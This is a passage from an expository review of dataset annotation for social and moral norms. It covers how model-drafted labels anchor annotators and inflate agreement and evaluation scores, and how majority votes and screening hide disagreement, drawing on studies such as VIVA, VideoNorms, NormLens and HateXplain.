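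Choosing to help someone cheat is an error that exposes a weakness in any general default of helping. The person in the picture may well want help, but other students have an interest in a fair exam. A default therefore needs to account for whose needs count, as well as how likely someone is to need help.

It doesn't follow that reporting is correct, since it may have won largely because the list contained nothing milder. Two of the alternatives would assist the cheating and another denies that anything is wrong, which leaves only reporting and looking away. The list has no option to speak to the student or to ask the teacher what the rules allow.

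The evidence matters more here than at the crossing, because a mistake does more harm. Exam rules on notes and calculators may differ, and a photograph rarely shows them. If reporting real cheating has a benefit of 5 and reporting an innocent student has a harm of 10, the same formula gives a threshold of 10/15, so an observer should be at least 67% sure before reporting. A teacher who only wanted to take a closer look would need much less certainty, because looking does very little harm to an innocent student.

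The right answer also depends on who is watching. An invigilator has a duty to act on suspected cheating. A fellow student may have the same duty under an honour code or may be free to decide, and people disagree about whether loyalty to a classmate should matter. If a model monitors exams through a camera, a policy of reporting suspected cheating would apply to every student it watches, including those who look around or move unusually because of a disability. The question in the dataset doesn't specify the observer's role, so an annotator has to assume one before choosing an answer.

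## What happens to the norms when a model drafts the annotations?

After VIVA's annotators edited the model's options for the exam picture, none of the options was a mild response, such as speaking to the student. Nobody outside the project can tell whether the annotators considered one and dropped it or never thought of it.

### Three ways a draft can change a label

When a model drafts annotations, its preferences among values can enter the dataset. A model that leans towards safety and away from privacy, like those that Han and colleagues tested, might favour intervention more often than a person who prizes privacy. *The Consensus Trap* cites research in which automated evaluations favoured the perspective of managers or decision-makers over that of the people harmed.

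Drafts can also cause anchoring, the pull of a first suggestion on a later judgement, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. An annotator with a draft may only check whether it is acceptable, and look for alternatives if it isn't, whereas with an empty form they would have to work out which action is best. In the road-crossing example, someone who would have written "wait unless asked" may accept "offer help" as good enough.

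Finally, a draft can leave something out. Suppose a model lists four actions for the crossing: take the person's arm, call the police, take a photo or walk on. A careful reviewer could correct the wording of all four without noticing that the list omits asking the person.

Comparing drafts from several models can reveal the models' preferences, and comparing reviewers who saw a draft with those who didn't can reveal anchoring. Omissions are harder to find because they show up only if some people write their own answers without seeing a list.

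### An experiment with 410 annotators

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested anchoring with text. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods. Their main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccines and community support during the Covid pandemic. Annotators marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

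One group worked without help. Three other groups saw labels from GPT-4, each in a different form:

- a line of suggested tags below the excerpt
- the same line with a note that the tags came from AI
- selections already highlighted in the form

The researchers repeated the first condition with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They also repeated it with GPT-4 on 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston. Altogether, 410 people made more than 7,000 annotations, and nobody took part in more than one condition.

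The suggestions did not save time, contrary to what Schroeder and colleagues had expected. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per New York excerpt without help, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions and 91 seconds with Llama's. The aided groups also rated the suggestions, which may account for some of the extra time.

The suggestions made annotators more confident. In all the New York conditions, aided annotators gave themselves higher ratings for confidence and for understanding the task and the community. In Boston, three of the four self-ratings were higher. But the aided and unaided groups did not differ significantly on the questions that tested basic understanding, where about 12% of answers were wrong overall.

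Their labels moved a long way towards the model's. The table gives the average share of GPT-4's suggested labels that annotators also chose.

| Annotators who had to agree | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Telling people that the tags came from AI made little difference. Highlighting the suggestions in advance affected unanimity most, producing the 38% in the last row.

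A shift of this size can change a study's findings. Unaided annotators found only four excerpts in which a speaker based a health decision on data, making this the rarest personal motivation in the set. Annotators who saw GPT-4's tags found 19, tying it for second most common. A health department that used the aided labels might conclude that the community needed more statistics.

These annotators judged what a speaker had mentioned, whereas VIVA's judged what someone ought to do. The experiment doesn't show whether people hold moral views more firmly than opinions about which themes appear in an excerpt, or are just as suggestible when a picture is ambiguous. The annotators were also crowdworkers, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether people with expertise or ties to the community would resist the suggestions better.

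### Testing a model against labels it suggested

Schroeder and colleagues also used the labels as an answer key and calculated each model's F1 score for every theme. F1, the score from the hate-speech tests above, combines precision (*P*), the share of the model's labels that are in the key, with recall (*R*), the share of the key's labels that the model found:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose a model marks 20 excerpts as mentioning trust. Unaided annotators mark 10, including 6 of the model's 20. Measured against their labels, the model's precision is 6/20, its recall is 6/10 and its F1 is 0.40. A second group of annotators reviews the model's labels and marks 18 excerpts, including 15 of the model's. Measured against this group's labels, precision is 15/20, recall is 15/18 and F1 is 0.79. The model's F1 almost doubles, although its labels are the same.

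This is close to what happened in the experiment. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 and Llama 0.44 when measured against the unaided annotators, but each scored 0.79 against annotators who had seen that model's suggestions. GPT-4's score rose most on a theme about health education from community organisations, from 0.20 to 0.76. It didn't rise at all on a theme about life after the pandemic, where GPT-4 had already scored 0.81 against the unaided annotators.

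Such a test is circular because the model is scored against a key it helped to produce. The score therefore partly measures how readily people accept the model's suggestions. As Schroeder and colleagues point out, nobody would recommend evaluating a model this way, but it can easily happen when a project asks people to approve a model's output and then treats the result as human judgement.

An answer key that leans towards GPT-4 would probably favour Llama too. When the researchers scored Llama against GPT-4's labels instead of those of unaided annotators, its average F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.62, so its labels were closer to GPT-4's than to the annotators'. (The appendix's F1 scores for individual themes average much lower, but the precision and recall figures beside them give 0.62.)

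None of this proves that the aided labels were worse. The unaided annotators were not experts, and in a preliminary exercise people from the same pool showed only low to moderate agreement. A suggestion could have drawn an annotator's attention to something they would otherwise have missed. To find out which labels were better, the researchers would have needed to compare both sets with an independent standard, such as the judgement of the community workers who had devised the themes.

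### Students who corrected the drafts

An older study is more encouraging. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), Beck, Lee and colleagues asked 21 social science students to label tweets as supporting measures against the pandemic, opposing them, commenting neutrally or being unrelated. Seven students worked without help, and seven saw suggestions from a German version of BERT, an early language model that is very small by today's standards. The researchers had trained it on 200 tweets labelled by four experts. The remaining seven also saw suggestions, but in their second round the researchers kept retraining the model on each student's own labels.

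The students rejected many suggestions. Those with the fixed model accepted 73% in the first round and 72% in the second, so they didn't become more trusting. They changed 99 suggestions from "comment" to "unrelated". The model wrongly suggested "comment" for a tweet about Naomi Campbell travelling in a protective suit, probably because the tweet contained the word "measures".

On 60 tweets with expert labels, the students who received the model's suggestions matched the experts 91% of the time, compared with 71% for the unaided students. Their agreement was also much higher, with a kappa of 0.78 against 0.48. But the 60 tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers had used to build the model, and its suggestions for them were right 97% of the time, so a student who accepted every suggestion would have done better than the group.

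The new tweets had no expert labels, so we can't tell how many wrong suggestions the students accepted. The published counts are weak evidence that they accepted some. Students with the fixed model labelled 42% of their new tweets "comment" and 33% "unrelated", while unaided students labelled 35% "comment" and 40% "unrelated". The researchers had drawn all the tweets at random, and the difference is in the direction of the model's most common error. With only seven students in each group, it could also come from individual habits. People could, however, correct many of a model's mistakes and still be anchored by others.

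Beck and colleagues excluded one student who accepted almost every suggestion and spent less than a second on each tweet. Without timing data, this student might have looked like an unusually consistent annotator.

Another difference from VIVA is that the drafts in this study came from a model trained on labels by the people who had written the guidelines, so they passed the experts' standard on to the students. That can be useful in prescriptive annotation. A general-purpose model such as GPT-4 has not been trained on the project's labels, and its drafts may reflect a standard that nobody on the project chose.

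### Topics missing from the draft

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on omission. Four policy experts identified the topics in long interviews about AI policy in India. Two worked without help and agreed on a list of 27 topics. The other two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and ended up with 12. They spent most of their effort merging or deleting the model's topics and added few of their own.

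All four experts then discussed both lists and settled on 20 topics. Five of these had no counterpart in GPT-4's list: policing and surveillance, civil society advocacy, policy institutions, academia and transportation. The experts firmly defended including policing and surveillance, although it covered only about 6% of the material. If all four had started from the model's list, that topic might never have come up.

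Each side had two people, each working on an assigned interview, so some of the difference may come from the people or the interviews. But the result is plausible, and it matters for value-laden labels. A draft may be especially likely to leave out considerations that come up rarely, such as whether a blind pedestrian wants help at all, without the reviewer noticing.

In the second part of the study, each expert labelled one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. Their average agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, was 0.44 without the suggestions and 0.72 with them, so expertise did not prevent anchoring here. Unlike Schroeder's crowdworkers, the experts also worked faster with suggestions, averaging 225 words a minute instead of 96, excluding one expert because of interruptions. The time saved may depend on the material, since hour-long interviews take far more reading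 than short excerpts.

### Norms drafted for two cultures

*VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used model-written drafts for the norms themselves. Its dataset contains 15-second clips from four US and four Chinese television shows, including *Friends* and the sitcom *iPartment*. For each clip, it records a social norm, whether someone followed or broke it, and the words and gestures that serve as evidence.

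The team first had people annotate clips from scratch, but this failed in a pilot. It then had Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google model, draft the annotations. The prompt listed ten kinds of norm, such as greetings, apologies and refusing a request, with a custom category for anything else. Gemini produced 514 drafts for the US clips and 501 for the Chinese ones, and three annotators from the relevant country checked each draft.

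The US annotators left between 74% and 82% of the fields unchanged, depending on the show. The Chinese annotators left between 47% and 58% unchanged. These are the acceptance rates for individual parts of the annotation:

| Part of the draft | US annotators | Chinese annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the setting | 95% | 43% |
| Category of norm | 85% | 49% |
| The norm itself | 83% | 42% |
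| Followed or broken | 86% | 74% |
| Spoken evidence | 77% | 35% |
| Non-verbal evidence | 80% | 46% |

Varimalla and colleagues conclude that Gemini performed worse on Chinese culture, in line with other research on language models. That is probably part of the explanation, but one of the largest gaps is in the description of the setting, which covers simple matters such as whether two characters are colleagues or siblings. Gemini may have understood the Chinese clips less well in general or written about them less well in Mandarin, and the three Chinese annotators may have been more thorough editors. The acceptance rates can't separate these explanations. A high rate also doesn't prove that the draft was good, because a careless reviewer leaves fields unchanged too.

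The Chinese annotators corrected over half of the norms they saw, which shows that reviewers can disagree strongly with a model. But this procedure checks whether the drafted norms are correct, not whether any are missing. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, along with the risk of anchoring. For example, a clip might show a young guest who greets the family politely and then sits down before the grandmother does. If Gemini drafts an annotation only about the greeting, reviewers can check whether the greeting was polite. The procedure doesn't ask them to look for a norm about seating, so the dataset may well lack one.

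The pilot also complicates the case against drafts, because a project that can't get usable annotations from scratch may have to choose between an incomplete set of norms and no dataset. The team tried to limit omissions by telling Gemini to look for ten categories of norm. This helps with norms that fit one of the categories, but somebody had to choose the categories too.

### From writing labels to approving them

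*The Consensus Trap* describes a broader shift in annotation, in which people audit a model's output instead of generating labels themselves. It argues that workers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree. Once a dataset contains millions of synthetic items, people can do little more than spot checks, and the project may appear to have more human oversight than it does.

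The evidence for this is a literature review that selected 346 papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025 and grouped their findings into themes. Such a review can show that many researchers have noticed a problem, but not how strong the effect is or how many annotation projects have it. The search terms also included phrases such as "invisible work" and "epistemic justice", which would tend to find authors already critical of the industry. The claim that the new arrangement effectively removes human voices seems too strong for VideoNorms, where the Chinese annotators rewrote so much.

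The review points to a possible cause that experiments on anchoring tend to overlook, which is the pressure on paid workers to guess what the requester wants. A draft from the requester's model could look like a strong hint, and a worker might then approve "offer help" while privately disagreeing. Training workers to resist anchoring would not prevent this.

### How drafts create agreement

Drafts can affect the usual signs of quality. Suppose that 60% of people working alone would choose "help" for the road crossing and 40% would choose "wait". If the model's draft is "help" and half of the dissenters adopt it, the share for "help" rises to 80%. If the draft is "wait" and equally persuasive, half of the 60% switch, and the share for "help" falls to 30%.

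| Who chooses "help" | No draft | Draft is "help" | Draft is "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| Both of two people | 36% | 64% | 9% |
| A majority of five people | 68% | 94% | 16% |

The second row is the product of the two people's probabilities, since they answer independently. Both choose "help" 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time unaided and 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time with the draft. A project manager who saw this increase might conclude that the question was clearer than it had seemed.

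A majority vote gives even less protection. Five annotators would usually produce the label "help" after one draft and "wait" after the other, even though their initial opinions of the picture were the same in both cases. By the arithmetic of Condorcet's jury theorem, adding annotators makes the majority more likely to follow the draft.

Correcting for chance doesn't solve the problem either. In a dataset made up entirely of such pictures, each with the same 60–40 split, two people working without drafts would agree 52% of the time. That is the rate expected by chance, so kappa would be 0. If the draft were "help" for half of the pictures and "wait" for the rest, agreement would rise to 63%, while the rate expected by chance would be 50.5%. Kappa would then be (0.63 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.25. The whole increase would come from people having seen the same draft.

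Real drafts may contain useful information, so some of the dissenters may have switched for good reasons. If the draft mentions a car they hadn't noticed, their new answer is better. The agreement figure would be the same whether or not they had good reasons to switch.

### Remedies

Few of the proposed remedies have been tested directly. Schroeder and colleagues tested one, labelling the suggestions as AI-generated, and found that it barely reduced their influence. Leaving the form blank and showing the draft separately seems better than filling in the answer, because people were most often unanimous when the interface had already highlighted the model's choice. But even showing the suggestions as a plain line of tags had a very large effect.

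A stronger measure is to have annotators record their own judgement before they see the draft. They can then revise it, and the project keeps both answers. The second answer could still be anchored to the draft, but comparing the two would show how often people changed their minds and in which direction. None of the studies above tested this order, although their unaided groups suggest that the first answers would differ considerably from the drafts. The project would lose much of the time that Choi's experts saved, but it might lose little on short items, since Schroeder's annotators saved no time. To catch omissions, the first question also has to be open, because annotators who choose from a model's list of actions can't choose one that the model left out.

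Another proposal is to show reviewers drafts from several models. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing alternative ideas or the model's confidence may reduce the effect, but they didn't test either. In their results, GPT-4 and Llama resembled each other more than they resembled people, so reviewers might mistake two similar drafts for independent confirmation and be influenced even more. Asking for opposing drafts may work better, for example one in favour of offering help and one in favour of waiting. Reviewers would then have to choose, although they might assume that these were the only reasonable answers.

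A blind sample has better support, at least for measuring the problem. The project gives randomly chosen items to people who never see a draft, then compares their labels with the reviewed ones. The experiments used control groups in essentially the same way. Suppose a project gets one blind judgement and one reviewed judgement for each of 200 pictures, about a sixth of VIVA's 1,240. If drafts raise the share of judgements for "help" from 60% to 80%, the project could estimate that shift to within about nine percentage points. With 50 pictures, the margin would be about 18 points, which is too wide to be of much use.

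The blind labels can also serve as a separate test set, which avoids the circularity. But they don't correct the rest of the dataset, and the failed VideoNorms pilot suggests they may be hard to obtain when annotators have to write a norm instead of choosing a label.

The simplest safeguard is to exclude the drafting model from the comparison, as VIVA did with GPT-4 Turbo. VideoNorms likewise left out Gemini and tested only open models. This removes the most direct form of circular evaluation and requires no extra work, but related models may still have an advantage. VIVA's comparison included GPT-4 Vision, also from OpenAI, and its high score could reflect greater ability, preferences similar to GPT-4 Turbo's, or both. Excluding the drafting model also does not remove its influence on the labels, so any model trained on them can still learn its preferences.

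## Does review by several annotators remove ambiguity, or only hide disagreement?

Annotators who never see a model's draft will still label some pictures differently. A project can respond with a second reader, a discussion, a vote or an adjudicator, and any of these can produce a single label for the road crossing. Whether that label is better than the original ones depends on why the annotators disagreed.

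### Four reasons for different labels

Suppose one annotator labels the crossing "offer help" and another labels it "wait unless asked". The difference could have any of these causes:

| Cause | Example at the crossing | What can resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | One annotator overlooked the cane or clicked the wrong button | A second reader |
| An unclear picture | The traffic light is outside the frame | More context, such as a wider photograph |
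| An unclear instruction | Nobody has said whether "help" includes asking a question | A more precise guideline |
| A difference in values | One annotator thinks strangers should offer, and the other finds unrequested offers intrusive | Nothing, unless somebody changes their mind |

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) cites similar causes of disagreement from earlier research on questions about images, including poor visual evidence, subjective questions and differences in expertise. Sometimes people only appeared to disagree because they used different words for the same thing.

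Extra annotators are very good at catching careless mistakes. If each annotator makes such a mistake on 5% of pictures, independently of the others, the majority of three will be wrong for that reason on only about 0.7%. Extra annotators help much less when the picture is unclear. If the right label depends on a traffic light outside the frame, more annotators can't see it either, and an adjudicator can only guess.

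Discussion can address several causes of disagreement at once. Annotators may point out the cane, realise they had imagined different traffic lights, or discover that they mean different things by "help". They may also understand each other perfectly and still disagree about what a stranger should do. An adjudicator can then choose a label, but this only adds another opinion and lets it overrule the others.

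### What an agreement score can show

Most projects that report on disagreement give a single figure for the whole dataset. Here is an invented example in which two annotators, A and B, label 100 pictures:

| | B: "help" | B: "no help" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "help" | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| A: "no help" | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 84 of the 100 pictures, a raw agreement of 84%. But each chooses "help" 88% of the time. If they chose at random at that rate, both would choose "help" on 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% of the pictures and "no help" on 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4%, so chance alone would produce about 79% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement between two annotators, as Fleiss' kappa does for larger groups. Here it is (0.84 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.24.

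The low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators were careless. If they had agreed on 42 pictures of each kind and split on the same 16, raw agreement would still be 84%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68. The 0.24 still reflects a real problem. At least one annotator chose "no help" for 20 pictures, which matter a great deal for a model that has to learn when to leave people alone, but both chose it for only 4 of them.

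Neither figure shows why A and B disagreed. Suppose that in all 16 disputed pictures A had chosen "help" and B "no help". Careless mistakes would normally go in both directions, so this pattern would suggest that B has a stricter standard for when to help, or understands the instructions differently. Yet kappa would rise only from 0.24 to 0.29.

Chen and Zhang (2023) observe in *Judgment Sieve* that projects often treat a high enough agreement score as proof of quality, and discard data or recruit more annotators until they reach it. In the invented example, deleting the 16 disputed pictures would raise both raw agreement and kappa to their maximum without changing any annotator's mind. The remaining dataset would contain 80 examples of helping and 4 of holding back.

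### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

An annotator who gives a single answer can't show how sure they are, so Chen and Zhang asked people to mark the whole range of ratings they would accept. Someone who is unsure marks a wide range, while two people who disagree mark ranges in different places.

The researchers turned this into two scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, an item's ambiguity is the average width of the ranges. For disagreement, they take the share of one person's range that overlaps with another's, subtract the overlap expected by chance (which is roughly the width of the other person's range), and reverse the sign. Here are two invented pairs of annotators who rate how appropriate it is to offer help:

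| | Annotator A | Annotator B | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsure | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Sure, but opposed | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the unsure pair had been asked for single ratings, they might have chosen 0.2 and 0.8 and looked just like the opposed pair.

Chen and Zhang tried this on two text tasks of 50 items each, rating how similar two words are and how toxic a comment from a Wikipedia discussion page is. One group of 25 crowdworkers rated the items with nothing added. A second group also saw an example sentence for each word or the comment that someone was replying to. A third group received extra guidelines, which other workers had written after discussing their own disagreements in groups of two or three.

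Context reduced ambiguity among the most ambiguous tenth of items by 21.4% for words and 25.7% for comments. Guidelines reduced disagreement among the most disputed tenth by 22.2% for words and 11.2% for comments. Each remedy therefore reduced the problem it was meant for, but each tenth contained only five of 50 items, with about five ratings per item in each condition. Items chosen for their extreme scores also tend to score lower when measured again, even if nothing has changed. This tendency is unlikely to explain all of the reduction, because context did not significantly reduce disagreement, and guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity, on the same sets of items.

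The remedies also had side effects. On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines made people significantly less sure of their answers, perhaps by giving them more to think about. Across all items, context slightly increased disagreement, by 2.06% for words and 3.54% for comments, although neither change met the researchers' threshold for significance. Chen and Zhang suggest that once people understood a comment's setting, they may have disagreed in new ways about what counts as toxic. In the crossing example, a wider photograph might similarly settle the disagreement about the traffic light but start one about strangers. When the researchers simulated giving each of the most uncertain items only the remedy it seemed to need, average ambiguity and disagreement fell, but not significantly.

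One of the guidelines was "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." Later annotators who followed it would agree more often, including any who privately think that an attack on a policy can be toxic, because a handful of crowdworkers had already decided the question for them. Those crowdworkers had been told on the discussion page that there was "no single correct answer", with the example of two opposite rules for judging the size of a circle, either of which would have been acceptable.

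This is sensible if the project only needs a consistent convention, but it means lower disagreement may come from a decision about values. Chen and Zhang's disagreement score can't show whether this has happened, because people who interpret an instruction differently will mark narrow ranges far apart, and so will people who hold different values. Annotators also can't mark ranges for labels like VIVA's, since there is no range between "offer help" and "wait". For categories, the dissertation *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd* proposes a method that uses earlier decisions as precedents.

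### Which disagreements discussion settles

Schaekermann and colleagues recruited 316 crowdworkers for two text tasks and let them say that a disagreement could not be resolved. The first task was to decide whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, and sarcasm has no agreed definition. The second, for which the workers had a written definition, was to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place.

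After labelling the texts alone, workers joined groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. They exchanged written arguments in two rounds and could highlight words as evidence. Then each person privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". The researchers analysed 308 groups, about a third of which had lost a member, leaving two people who disagreed.

Groups were less likely to agree when members attributed their disagreement to personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence in the text. If everyone in a group cited personal taste, the odds of agreement were about 12% of what they were if nobody did, other things being equal. However, workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have decided that a case was subjective because they had failed to agree on it.

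In the factual task, workers' labels for the 25 sentences with a known answer were more accurate after discussion than before. Smaller groups who reconsidered alone, or who only saw that others disagreed, did not improve significantly, so the arguments themselves seem to have caused the improvement. The comparison left out answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable", which may overstate the improvement if those were the hardest ones.

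The sarcasm task had no known answers, so the researchers couldn't measure whether discussion improved the labels. But groups were at least as likely to agree about sarcasm as about the factual sentences. People can evidently reach a shared answer through discussion whether or not there is a correct one, so a project that reports only that its annotators "reached consensus" has not shown that it resolved an ambiguity.

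How people reach agreement also matters. Groups agreed more often when one member wrote much more than the others. On the factual task, this also made the agreed answer more likely to be correct, perhaps because someone who knew the definition explained it. On a question about what strangers owe each other, the same pattern could simply mean that the most persistent person won. Workers also had a financial reason to agree, because they earned a 50-cent bonus only if everyone in the group chose the same correct answer.

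The researchers found no sign that people simply followed the majority. Groups that began two against one adopted the majority's label about half the time. But the other half includes groups that never agreed as well as those that adopted the minority's label, so groups could still have adopted the majority's label far more often than the minority's.

### What a majority vote does to a minority

Many projects skip discussion and take a vote. Imagine a population in which 60% would choose "help" for the crossing and 40% would choose "wait", and nobody has slipped or misunderstood anything. A project draws annotators from it at random:

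| Annotators | Chance that the label is "help" | Chance that a second panel gives the same label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 5 | 68% | 57% |
| 101 | 98% | 96% |

This is the arithmetic of Condorcet's jury theorem, except that here 60% is the share of people who hold a view, not the chance that each of them is right. With five annotators, the label changes often enough that someone who repeated the exercise would probably notice. With 101, it is almost perfectly stable. The population is just as divided as before, but a user who sees only "help" cannot tell whether 60% or 95% of people agree with it. More votes therefore identify the majority view more reliably, but the user learns nothing about the minority unless the project also publishes the count.

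Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied what this does to models. They used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The three disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. On 42.6% of the disputed test posts, all three saw something wrong but were divided between "hate speech" and "offensive".

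The researchers say that disagreement is concentrated at the boundary between hate and offence, but their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. Their statistical test shows that posts labelled "offensive" are disputed more often (67.9%) than those labelled "hate speech" (50.5%) or "normal" (35.5%). But "offensive" is the middle category and borders on both others, so one would expect more disputes there whatever the annotators' values are.

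The researchers then trained three versions of BERT. The first learned from majority labels and the second from the proportions of votes. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and the researchers averaged these outputs to get a prediction. All three versions matched the majority label on at least 80% of the undisputed posts, but only on 55% to 58% of the disputed ones. The gap was wider for the version with separate outputs.

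Not all of those misses should count as errors. When annotators split two to one, a model that gives the minority answer gets no credit, although a person gave the same answer. The researchers' finding about confidence is more worrying. On posts split between "hate speech" and "offensive", the model trained on majority labels was on average 71% confident when it got the answer wrong, which means when it picked a label that at most one of the three annotators had chosen. The model trained on proportions was 65% confident in its wrong answers, and the one with separate outputs was 50% confident.

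Training on majority labels seems to make a model overconfident where people disagree. Part of the drop to 50% may come from averaging 106 outputs, which tends to lower confidence everywhere. To show that this model is better calibrated, the researchers would have needed to compare its confidence with its accuracy on all posts, including those it predicted correctly.

HateXplain also offers a way to test for slips, because annotators highlighted the words that led them to their label. Among pairs who chose different harmful labels, 58.2% shared more than half of all the words that either highlighted, and some highlighted exactly the same words. Muhumuza and colleagues infer that these people read the post properly and set different thresholds for hate. That is plausible, although in a short post with one slur even a careless reader would probably highlight the slur. The overlap also doesn't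 show where the thresholds came from. Two annotators could agree about how bad a post is and still interpret the words "hate speech" differently, which would be a problem with the instructions. The researchers acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to separate real differences from noise.

They propose replacing the categories with a graduated scale of harm, for example from 1 to 5. This would preserve more of what annotators think, but somebody would still have to choose a cut-off, as with DIVE's five-point scale.

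### Keeping divided pictures apart

NormLens, an older image dataset, preserved disagreement between annotators instead of resolving it by vote. In *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) paired photographs with actions that are usually harmless but might be wrong in that setting, such as reading a book while driving. Five people judged whether each action was wrong, okay or physically impossible in the picture, and explained why.

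The researchers then sorted the situations by how far people agreed:

| Judgements | Situations |
|---|---|
| Unanimous | 934 |
| Split between "wrong" and "okay" | 322 |
| Split between "wrong" and "impossible" | 351 |
| Split between "okay" and "impossible" | 376 |
| Split between all three | 230 |

The annotators disagreed on more than half of the situations. Of the 1,049 with a two-way split, only 322 were purely about right and wrong. In the other 727 (69%), at least one annotator thought the action was impossible, and may have interpreted the photograph or the word "impossible" differently from the others. Treating every split as a clash of values would greatly overstate how much the annotators disagreed about morality.

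Unanimous labels can also hide disagreement. If 80% of a population considers an action okay and 20% considers it wrong, five people chosen at random will all agree about a third of the time. With a 60–40 split, they will all agree about 9% of the time. The unanimous set will therefore include some contested situations. It also can't reflect views that no annotator held, and all the annotators were English speakers in Canada, the UK or the US.

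Han and colleagues tested models separately on situations where the annotators were unanimous and situations where they split two ways. On the split set, a model's answer was correct if it matched any annotator's, so a lone dissenter's answer counted as much as the one the other four gave. This respects minority views but makes the test easier. Random guessing would score about 67%, compared with 33% on the unanimous set. The tests excluded the 230 situations that split annotators three ways, although the researchers planned to release them with the rest.

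Before testing, the researchers had one other worker mark each judgement and its explanation "I agree" or "I do not agree", and kept only those marked "I agree". They wanted to remove explanations that made no sense, such as the claim that reading while driving is fine because reading is always good. But a reviewer can understand an argument and still disagree with it. Someone who thinks it is rude to read at a concert might reject a sensible explanation of why it's okay, and a minority judgement is more likely than a majority one to go to a reviewer who holds the opposite view.

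The published averages give some reason for concern. Each situation started with five judgements. After screening, situations that people unanimously called "wrong" had 4.30 left on average, a loss of about 14%, while those unanimously called "impossible" had 4.76 left, a loss of about 5%. Among the divided situations, the loss was about 14% for splits between "wrong" and "okay" but only 7% for splits between "okay" and "impossible". The screening therefore removed the most judgements where personal values had the most influence. This may be because moral judgements are harder to explain well, but the researchers don't report how many of the rejected judgements were dissents. If they sorted the situations after the screening, rejecting a dissent could also have turned a four-to-one split into a unanimous verdict.

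A fairer screening question would be "Does this explanation fit the picture and support the label?", with a separate question about whether the reviewer agrees. Several reviewers per explanation would help too, since one person's refusal was enough to remove a judgement from NormLens.

### Finding out where people will disagree

Disagreement is easiest to see when many people rate every item. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), the same 100 people in the United States each rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included many borderline requests, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. The raters disagreed most about requests of medium to fairly high harm, and less about those at the harmless end.

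Because everyone rated every request, the researchers could test whether people apply consistent personal standards. They gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 requests and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it received the group's average ratings instead. Careless errors can't be predicted this way, so some of the disagreement must come from stable differences between people. These need not all be differences in values, since one person may habitually give higher numbers than another who is equally concerned, and a model could learn that habit too.

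Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or about 7% counting combinations of traits. Features of the request, such as whether it involved harm to a child, explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that traits could never have explained much, because most of the variation was between requests. But the result is another reason to record each annotator's answers, not only which groups they belong to.

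Collecting a hundred opinions on each of VIVA's 1,240 pictures would be expensive, because it would take 124,000 judgements. Five opinions per picture are much cheaper, but if only 60% of people would label a picture "help", at least four of the five annotators will choose that label about a third of the time. A project could save money by asking many people only about the items likely to divide them, if it could identify those items in advance.

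Annotators may not be able to predict whether others will agree with their labels. Schaekermann and colleagues asked workers to do this. Their predictions had a balanced accuracy of 61% on the factual task, where guessing would give 50%, and were no better than chance on the sarcasm task. This raises doubts about datasets such as VIVA, whose annotators had to estimate what most people would do.

Models may be able to predict where annotators will disagree. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this, using written arguments that annotators had linked to human values. For example, one annotator linked an argument for a multi-party political system to concern for everyone's welfare, while another linked it to achievement and personal security. The first method models each of four annotators separately and checks whether their predicted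 answers differ. The second trains a model directly on whether the four disagreed.

Direct training worked far better, with average F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.80. Modelling the annotators one by one gave scores between 0.25 and 0.36, below the 0.51 the researchers report for random guessing. This indirect method may have done so badly because a wrong prediction for any one of the four annotators can create a false disagreement or hide a real one. Some of the gap may also come from the direct models' training data, which the researchers had balanced with paraphrased examples.

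Such a model could help a project decide where to spend its money, but it would not show why people will disagree there. Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge that real differences of interpretation can be mixed up with noise. Their model also learned to predict disagreement from only four annotators, all with a Western background. If a project trained a model on labels from sighted annotators who all favour "offer help", the model would probably classify the road crossing as uncontroversial, and the project would have no reason to ask anyone else.

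### What a dataset should record

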